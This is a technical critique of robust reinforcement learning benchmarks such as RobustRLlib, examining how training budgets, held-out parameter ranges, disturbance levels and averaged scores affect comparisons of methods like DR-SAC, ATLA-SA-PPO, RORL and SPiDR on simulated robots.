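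Using the same base learner for every method can also disadvantage a method designed for a different learner. RARL originally used TRPO, which doesn't reuse old episodes. TD3 does reuse them, and many come from earlier versions of the adversary, so the agent could keep training against attacks that the current adversary no longer makes. RARL's weak results with TD3 therefore don't necessarily show how it would perform with TRPO.

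These are good reasons not to force every method into the same training setup, but they don't justify attributing a method's better results to the wrong cause. A paper that claims an adversary improves robustness should hold everything except the adversary constant. If a paper instead recommends a complete system to engineers, each method can use its own learner and code, provided all of them get the resources an engineer would have.

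### Separate tracks and held-out ranges

A benchmark could accommodate both kinds of claim by ranking methods in separate tracks according to what they may use in training. The two classes in RRLS are a starting point, but they combine methods with rather different requirements. Domain randomization can train a policy on a batch of slightly different robots whose masses are unknown, whereas M2TD3 requires each mass to be known and adjustable.

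| Track | Available in training | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal only | episodes under the nominal model | TD3, SAC, NR-MDP, AD-RRL |
| Random models | episodes under models drawn from a training range, with hidden parameters | domain randomization, EPOpt |
| Chosen models | a simulator whose parameters the method can read and set | M2TD3, IWOCS, RAPO |

A method could also enter any track that offers more access than it needs. Domain randomization could then compete with M2TD3 in the track that allows chosen models, and the difference between the best scores in two tracks would roughly indicate how much the additional access helps. Agents that read the true parameters during the test would need a separate ranking in each track.

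Chen and colleagues precisely specify each test disturbance in RobustRLlib by its source, the quantity changed, the mode, the magnitude, the rule for drawing new values, an optional schedule and a random seed. Entries in a track would need a similar record of training that lists the models used, the inputs to the policy and critic, the total number of simulated steps and the computing time.

Tuning complicates the nominal-only track. Researchers using a method with a KL limit have to choose $\epsilon$, but no formula converts a range of masses into a value of $\epsilon$, since changing the mass in a deterministic simulator usually makes the divergence infinite. They will therefore want to try several values on altered models. A strict track would forbid this, while a more practical one would allow a small fixed set of altered models for tuning and count every episode run on them.

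All three tracks would need separate ranges for training, validation and testing. Kim and Sreenath's sweep would be easy to divide this way. Methods could be trained at 0.8 to 1.2 times the nominal mass, validated at 0.7 and 1.3 to choose settings and checkpoints, and tested at 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.5.

Testing only outside the training range would put M2TD3 at a disadvantage, however, because its objective covers only the range it trains on. The test should also include new models from inside that range, placed between the points used for validation. Reporting results inside and outside the range separately would show whether a method fails inside its training range or only outside it. Keeping the test models secret until researchers submit their policies would prevent tuning on them. Drawing new models for each round would also prevent gradual tuning from one paper to the next.

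A range is only held out if nothing in training reaches it, which can be difficult to verify. Kim and Sreenath treat masses outside 0.8 to 1.2 as new to the policy, but they attribute the weaker results without reweighting to training that undersampled the harmful models at the extremes. Reweighting only changes how often the existing simulators appear. If none of them had a mass below 0.8 or above 1.2, reweighting couldn't have added masses outside that range. A reader would need the list of parameters in the ensemble to know which results are out of range.

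Their drone experiment separates training and test conditions more clearly. The drone carries a load on a cable and has to move the load along a set path. Training covered loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 metres, and the test used 0.5 kg and 1 metre, with disturbing forces up to twice as strong. PPO crashed in 40 per cent of test episodes, PPO with domain randomization in 12 per cent and RAPO in none.

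The paper bases the crash rates on 20 episodes, but 20 episodes can't give a rate of 12 per cent, so the rates may be averages over several policies. If RAPO's rate came from only 20 episodes, having no crashes would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true crash rate of up to about 14 per cent. RAPO's lead over plain PPO would then be convincing, but not its lead over domain randomization.

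## One common test for twenty algorithms

RobustRLlib removes some of these differences, because Chen and colleagues trained every algorithm themselves and tested them all with the same procedure. Their main comparison covers 6 standard and 14 robust algorithms and 220 settings, with five training seeds and 20 paired episodes per setting. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check its results. Two of its authors, Shangding Gu and Laixi Shi, also worked on Robust-Gymnasium. Shi also co-authored two methods in the library: RSC, from *Seeing is not Believing* (2023), and SPiDR, which is for robots with safety limits.

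### How the library specifies a disturbance

Every disturbance in RobustRLlib has seven entries, which the table lists for three changes to the hopper. Actuator gear is the simulator's multiplier for motor strength.

| Entry | Weaker gravity | Random link masses | Fluctuating motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | dynamics | dynamics | dynamics |
| Factor | gravity | link mass | actuator gear |
| Mode | parametric | stochastic | non-stationary |
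| Magnitude (multiple of nominal) | 0.8 | 0.81–1.17 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Resampling rule | fixed | new draw each episode | follows the schedule |
| Schedule | none | none | sine wave, 500 steps per cycle |
| Seed | no effect | fixes the draws | no effect |

With these entries, another laboratory can repeat a test without guessing how long a change lasts, which Robust-Gymnasium's descriptions sometimes leave open.

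A change can come from the dynamics, observations, actions, rewards (or safety costs), latency or semantics. Semantic changes alter the scene, for instance by moving the goal or changing the lighting. Latency is a separate source because the policy chose the delayed command based on an earlier state, so the next state no longer depends only on the current state and the latest action.

### Two tracks with 110 settings each

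Eight online algorithms, which learn by acting in a simulator, ran on 110 of the 220 settings. Twelve offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed dataset of about a million recorded transitions per task, ran on the other 110.

| Track | Standard | Robust, for dynamics | Robust, for observations | Robust, for semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | SAC, PPO | DR-SAC, RARL-PPO, RARL-TRPO | ATLA, ATLA-SA | RSC-SAC |
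| Offline | IQL, TD3+BC, MOPO, SynthER | RFQI, RAMBO, ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL | RORL, ATLA-IQL | RSC-IQL |

DR-SAC is SAC with domain randomization. RARL's adversary applies forces, as it did in 2017, with a limit of 5 newtons on the hopper's foot. RORL limits how much the policy and its value estimates change when a recorded state is slightly altered. FWM trains a network to generate several future steps at once and learns from those predictions.

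Both tracks use Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker. The online track adds a reaching arm, a U-shaped maze and a car race, and the offline track adds a hand that opens a door, an open maze and a lunar lander.

Of the 220 settings, 212 change the dynamics, mostly through gravity, body shape, motor strength or friction. The other eight disturb the actions in the two mazes. None of the 220 alters the observations, so the main comparison tests six of the 14 robust methods only on changes they weren't designed for.

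### How settings get their level

Chen and colleagues sort each factor's settings into four levels, Q1 to Q4, which they describe as displacement from nominal. The table gives the multipliers for Hopper and four less regular cases.

| Task and factor | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: gravity, body shape or motor strength | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.7 and 1.3 | 0.6 and 1.4 |
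| Car race: motor strength | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 and 1.6 |
| Car race: surface friction | 0.9 and 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| U-shaped maze: motor strength | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Reaching arm: motor strength | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |

Hopper's levels are symmetrical, and HalfCheetah and Walker use the same ones. Each setting changes only one factor, so Hopper has 24 settings instead of the 729 needed to cover every combination of nine values for three factors. The main comparison therefore never tests combined changes, such as a heavy hopper with weak motors.

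The other tasks follow no clear rule. Motor strengths of 0.6 and 1.4 are equally far from 1, but they are in Q2 and Q3 respectively for the car race. Eight of the 34 rows in the full list separate equal distances in this way. Measured as a ratio, 0.6 is the larger change, which matches its higher rank in the maze but not its lower rank in the car race. The two rows for disturbed actions have no numerical distance, and an attack that opposes the policy's chosen action is in Q1 for the U-shaped maze but in Q4 for the open one.

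The researchers don't say whether they ordered these settings by how much the scores fell. If they ordered them that way, part of the decline from Q1 to Q4 would come from putting the harder settings in the higher levels. The three walking robots, which make up half of each track's score, don't have this problem.

A level also means different things on different tasks. The reaching arm's motors are weaker at Q1 than the hopper's are at Q4. The test of $\pi_{0.5}$, the camera-guided policy, has a better reference point. Logs from the real robot recorded an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians, which both correspond to Q2. For those two factors, Q1 is therefore milder than the real robot's conditions and Q3 is harsher. However, the test scores how closely the robot tracked a recorded demonstration, so it doesn't directly measure how often the robot inserted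 the battery.

### The lead of robust methods

Averaged over all algorithms, robust methods scored 10.3 points more than standard ones at Q1 and 5.1 points more at Q4. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew.

The shrinking lead doesn't show that robust training stops working under larger changes. If both groups lost half their score, a lead of 10.3 points would fall to about 5.15 while the ratio between the groups stayed the same. The lead is also largest where conditions are closest to normal, so part of it may come from better ordinary performance. The researchers also ran the nominal settings, and comparing the lead there with the Q1 figure would show how much of that figure comes from changed dynamics.

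The robust group also has a larger share of online algorithms: six of 14 (43 per cent), compared with two of six (33 per cent) in the standard group. If every algorithm counts equally and online algorithms scored 30 points more than offline ones, the difference in shares alone would give the robust group a lead of 2.9 points. If offline algorithms scored more, the difference in shares would reduce the robust group's lead.

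Comparing each method with its own base learner avoids this problem. The table gives both kinds of gain, with 95 per cent bootstrap intervals.

| Family | Gain over own base learner | Methods in that gain | Gain over the six standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, changed simulator | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
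| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Offline, generated futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

Weighted by the number of methods, the gains average 7.9 points over the standard group and 4.1 over base learners. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the second omits four methods, including RORL, that have no matching base learner in the comparison. The difference between the two comparisons is clearest for the methods that generate futures. All three build on IQL, which is a strong algorithm here, and they lead the standard group by 9.8 points but IQL by only 2.5, with an interval that includes zero.

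By the same weighting, online methods gained about 5.9 points over their base learners and offline methods gained 2.2. Chen and colleagues suggest the gap arises because a fixed dataset covers too few conditions and offline methods must be cautious about actions missing from the data. Both explanations are plausible, but half the tasks differ between the tracks, and two of the five offline methods in this average are the only members of their family. The bootstrap intervals cover variation between training seeds, not the choice of methods, so another offline method might do much better.

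### An average without a worst case

The paper begins with the worst-case objective, but its main score is an average of averages. For task $i$ with $F_i$ factors and $C_{if}$ settings of factor $f$, an algorithm's overall score is

$$\bar S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{1}{F_i}\sum_{f=1}^{F_i}\frac{1}{C_{if}}\sum_{c=1}^{C_{if}} S_{ifc}.$$

Each Hopper setting has a weight of 1/144 because the track has six tasks and Hopper has three factors with eight settings each. Each reaching-arm setting has a weight of 1/48, three times as much, only because that task has fewer settings.

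As with RRLS's grid mean, a single failure barely changes this average. If a hopper policy scores 80 everywhere but falls to 0 when gravity is 0.6 times normal, its overall score drops by 0.56 points. Chen and colleagues don't report each policy's lowest score, so their results can't show whether domain randomization loses to other methods in the worst case, as it did to M2TD3 in RRLS. The library doesn't include M2TD3. The test also has no adversary that learns to change the physics, because its adversarial settings attack only observations and actions.

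### Training budgets and ranges

Within a track, all algorithms are tested the same way, but each is trained with its own procedure. SAC, DR-SAC and RSC-SAC trained for 1 million steps, PPO and the RARL versions for 2 million, and ATLA and ATLA-SA for about 5 million. Most offline algorithms trained for 1 million updates, but RORL trained for 3 million on the walking robots and the door task. RFQI trained for 500,000 larger updates and, unlike the others, could be tested on its best checkpoint instead of its last.

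The researchers name ATLA-SA-PPO as the strongest robust algorithm in the online track and RORL as the strongest in the offline track. ATLA-SA-PPO trained for at least as many steps as any other online algorithm, and RORL made more updates than any other offline algorithm, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the methods from that of longer training.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the unequal budgets. First, PPO needs more steps than SAC, but each step takes less time. On Walker, 2 million PPO steps took 0.8 hours and 1 million SAC steps took 1.6 hours. Second, they kept the official settings for ATLA, which also gave plain PPO only 2 million steps. The ATLA paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), says that training with an adversary typically takes more steps to converge. That is a good reason to give ATLA 5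 million steps, but it doesn't justify stopping PPO at 2 million. PPO was still improving between 1 and 2 million steps in RobustRLlib's learning curves, so a PPO run of 5 million steps would be a natural control.

ATLA-SA-PPO also has a memory of 100 steps, which can help a policy infer that its motors are weak. The ATLA paper included PPO with memory among its baselines, but RobustRLlib compares ATLA-SA-PPO with PPO without memory.

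The gain of 6.6 points for methods that change the simulator is more convincing because DR-SAC and RARL-PPO had the same budget as their base learners. The gain evidently comes from these two methods, since the comparison has no plain TRPO to match RARL-TRPO.

DR-SAC trained with varied dynamics, but the changes were mostly smaller than those in the test. On the three walking robots, it trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal, so the Q1 settings lie on the edges of its training range and the other levels lie outside it. In the U-shaped maze, it trained with up to 7.5 newtons of friction and was tested with 10 to 40. DR-SAC's results therefore mostly measure how well training on a narrow range prepares a policy for larger changes. Domain randomization over 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal might improve scores at Q4, or it might reduce performance near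 the nominal model.

### Stated targets and measured strengths

A second experiment varies the source of the disturbance on Hopper. Each track has 22 disturbances, of which 20 act during the test, with five each for observations, actions, dynamics and latency. The five dynamics disturbances are motors that stay at 0.8 times normal strength, motors that weaken to 0.8 times normal strength over 1,000 steps, motors whose strength fluctuates, pushes of 60 newtons on the torso, and small random errors that alter the robot's state at every step.

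Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target doesn't reliably predict where it does best. In the online track, DR-SAC led on dynamics and delayed execution, and ATLA-SA-PPO led on observations and actions. Each was designed for only one of the two disturbances it led on. In the offline track, the leader varied with the source of the disturbance. RARL was also designed for changed dynamics but didn't lead there, so the target alone is not enough to choose a method. The target still seems a reasonable first guide, particularly since the methods designed for dynamics also did best on changed dynamics in the main comparison.

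The observation result has a technical problem. Two of the five settings use an attack that follows the policy's gradient. According to the appendix, this attack requires a policy without memory, but ATLA-SA-PPO's policy has memory. It isn't clear how the researchers ran the attack against it, or whether ATLA-SA-PPO faced the same attack as the other algorithms.

All these results come from a single robot, the hopper. The dynamics ranking mostly concerns motors and pushes, because no setting in this experiment changes gravity or the hopper's mass or friction.

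### Several disturbances at once

The compound tests combine changes engineers have used to train real robots. The Hopper version adapts the training ranges of *OmniH2O* (2024), a system for controlling a humanoid robot remotely. The Pusher version, in which an arm pushes an object to a goal, adapts the ranges in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017). Peng and colleagues randomised 95 properties of a simulated arm and its surroundings, including the mass of each link and the damping of each joint, and the resulting policy could push a puck with a real arm.

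Chen and colleagues ran only ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL on these tests. Changed dynamics lowered scores the most on both tasks. On Hopper, latency had the next largest effect and reduced the score by about two thirds, although the delay was only one or two control steps of 8 milliseconds. On Pusher, moving the goal reduced the score by a quarter. With everything combined, both algorithms fell below half of their nominal score.

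The ranking of the sources depends on the size of each disturbance. Pusher's link masses range from 0.03 to 32 times nominal and its joint damping from 0.02 to 1,800 times, while the sensor noise is only an eighth of each reading's usual spread, so dynamics would be expected to do the most damage there. Hopper's ranges are much milder. The caption describes them as the reference system's own, but they match OmniH2O's raised to the power 0.6. For example, OmniH2O varies link mass from 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal, and the Hopper test varies it from 0.81 to 1.17.

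The choice of algorithms also matters, because ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL were both designed to handle false observations and may be unusually sensitive to changed dynamics. DR-SAC performed best under both changed dynamics and delayed execution in the earlier Hopper experiment, so running it on the compound test would show whether dynamics and latency remain the worst problems for a policy better prepared for them.

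Memory may also matter, since Peng and colleagues report that policies with memory handled variation in training better than policies without it.

### Inside, on the edge of and beyond the training range

The tests on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, separate familiar from unfamiliar conditions. Chen and colleagues trained five methods with three seeds each in Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel. They randomised the physics for DR-PPO, ATLA-PPO and SPiDR-PPO, and used the nominal robot for PPO and RAMU-PPO. RAMU has a safety limit and gives bad outcomes extra weight.

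Each policy ran for 128 episodes in each of 31 conditions. Two conditions are nominal, one on flat ground and one on rough ground. Of the other 29, six lie inside the randomised range, 18 on its edge and five beyond it.

| Factor | Training range | Test beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact friction | 0.2–1.1 | 0.1 |
| Link mass, multiple of nominal | 0.7–1.3 | 1.5 |
| Shift in centre of mass | up to 0.1 m | 0.15 m |
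| Torque noise, share of motor limit | up to 10% | 20% |
| Action delay | 20–60 ms | 80 ms |

The tests inside the range check whether the policy learned to handle the conditions it was trained on. If it fails there, a wider range is unlikely to help. The edge tests cover conditions that are rare in training, since only a tenth of uniform draws between 0.7 and 1.3 land within 0.03 of either end. A policy trained for average return can perform poorly in these conditions without lowering that average much. Failures that appear only beyond the range suggest that the range was too narrow. PPO serves as a control because it wasn't trained on any of these ranges. If DR-PPO beats PPO inside the range but not beyond it, the benefit of randomised training is mostly limited to the conditions it covered.

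The published summary makes little use of this design. The G1 performance score averages only the five conditions beyond the range. The safety score is the share of episodes in which the robot stays up for 20 seconds with action delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds, most of which lie inside the range. The two policies with the highest performance survived only about a quarter of these episodes. If the test used four equally spaced delays, they may have always survived at 20 milliseconds and never at the other three, or survived a quarter of the time at each. An engineer whose robot has a 20-millisecond delay would need to know which of these happened. SPiDR-PPO had both the highest return and the highest survival under these delays.

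It is also not entirely clear which conditions DR-PPO trained under. The table of training ranges lists a push of 1 metre per second every 5 seconds, but DR-PPO's own settings for G1 list corrupted observations and gentler pushes every 10 to 15 seconds, with no range for friction or mass. If those settings are complete, DR-PPO had not trained under some of the conditions described as "inside the range".

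All five tests beyond the range go in one direction, so G1 is never tested with links lighter than 0.7 times nominal. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests both directions for Hopper and Walker. It scales mass or friction in equal ratios from 0.44 to 2.25 times nominal, treats 0.66 to 1.52 as familiar, and tests extrapolation at 0.44 to 0.53 and at 1.95 to 2.25. The gaps between the familiar and extrapolation ranges keep robots that are only slightly unfamiliar out of the extrapolation score.

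### The drawer and the joint limits

In the second Isaac Lab task, a Franka robot arm opens a drawer. The test has two control conditions and 14 others that each move one factor beyond its training range. These 14 cover both directions for every factor except delay. An episode succeeds if the drawer opens more than 0.30 metres. It is safe if the total cost for pushing the joints towards their limits stays below 20.

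DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO both succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes, so a benchmark that measured only success would have ranked them as equal. But SPiDR-PPO stayed within the joint-limit budget in 84 per cent of episodes, while DR-PPO never did.

This gap may have little to do with changed dynamics. DR-PPO's objective contains no joint-limit cost, so its training did not penalize straining the joints even under normal conditions. Chen and colleagues conclude that only the robust safe methods, RAMU-PPO and particularly SPiDR-PPO, kept both performance and safety high on both tasks. They were also the only two methods trained with a cost budget.

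As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, describe what their method adds to a cost budget. An agent under domain randomization can simply keep its average cost within a limit $d$. But suppose the cost is 10 on nine robots and 60 on a tenth. The average is 15, within a limit of 20, although the tenth robot exceeds the limit threefold. SPiDR therefore also simulates each step on several differently randomised robots and measures how much their next states disagree. The agent trains with the cost

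$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s'_j),$$

where $s'_j$ is the $j$-th number in the next state and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The agent learns to avoid actions whose outcome depends strongly on the physics. As and colleagues prove that the policy will respect the limit on the real robot if the penalty is at least as large as the possible error in the simulator's costs.

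The proof concerns the expected cost, while the drawer test counts the individual episodes that exceed the limit. A policy could meet its limit on average even if 16 per cent of its episodes exceed it, so the published figure can't show whether SPiDR-PPO met the limit it was trained to meet.

In Isaac Lab, each method gets the same number of main simulation steps, about 157 million on the drawer. SPiDR-PPO also runs eight extra simulations for each step, which don't count towards that total. ATLA-PPO's adversary uses part of the budget, so its agent gets half as many steps as DR-PPO's.

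A further run of SPiDR-PPO with $\lambda$ set to zero could separate the two parts of SPiDR's advantage. This version would still train with randomised physics and a cost budget, but without the penalty for disagreement. The difference between it and DR-PPO would show the effect of including the cost in training, and any further improvement from the full method would show the effect of preparing for uncertain dynamics.
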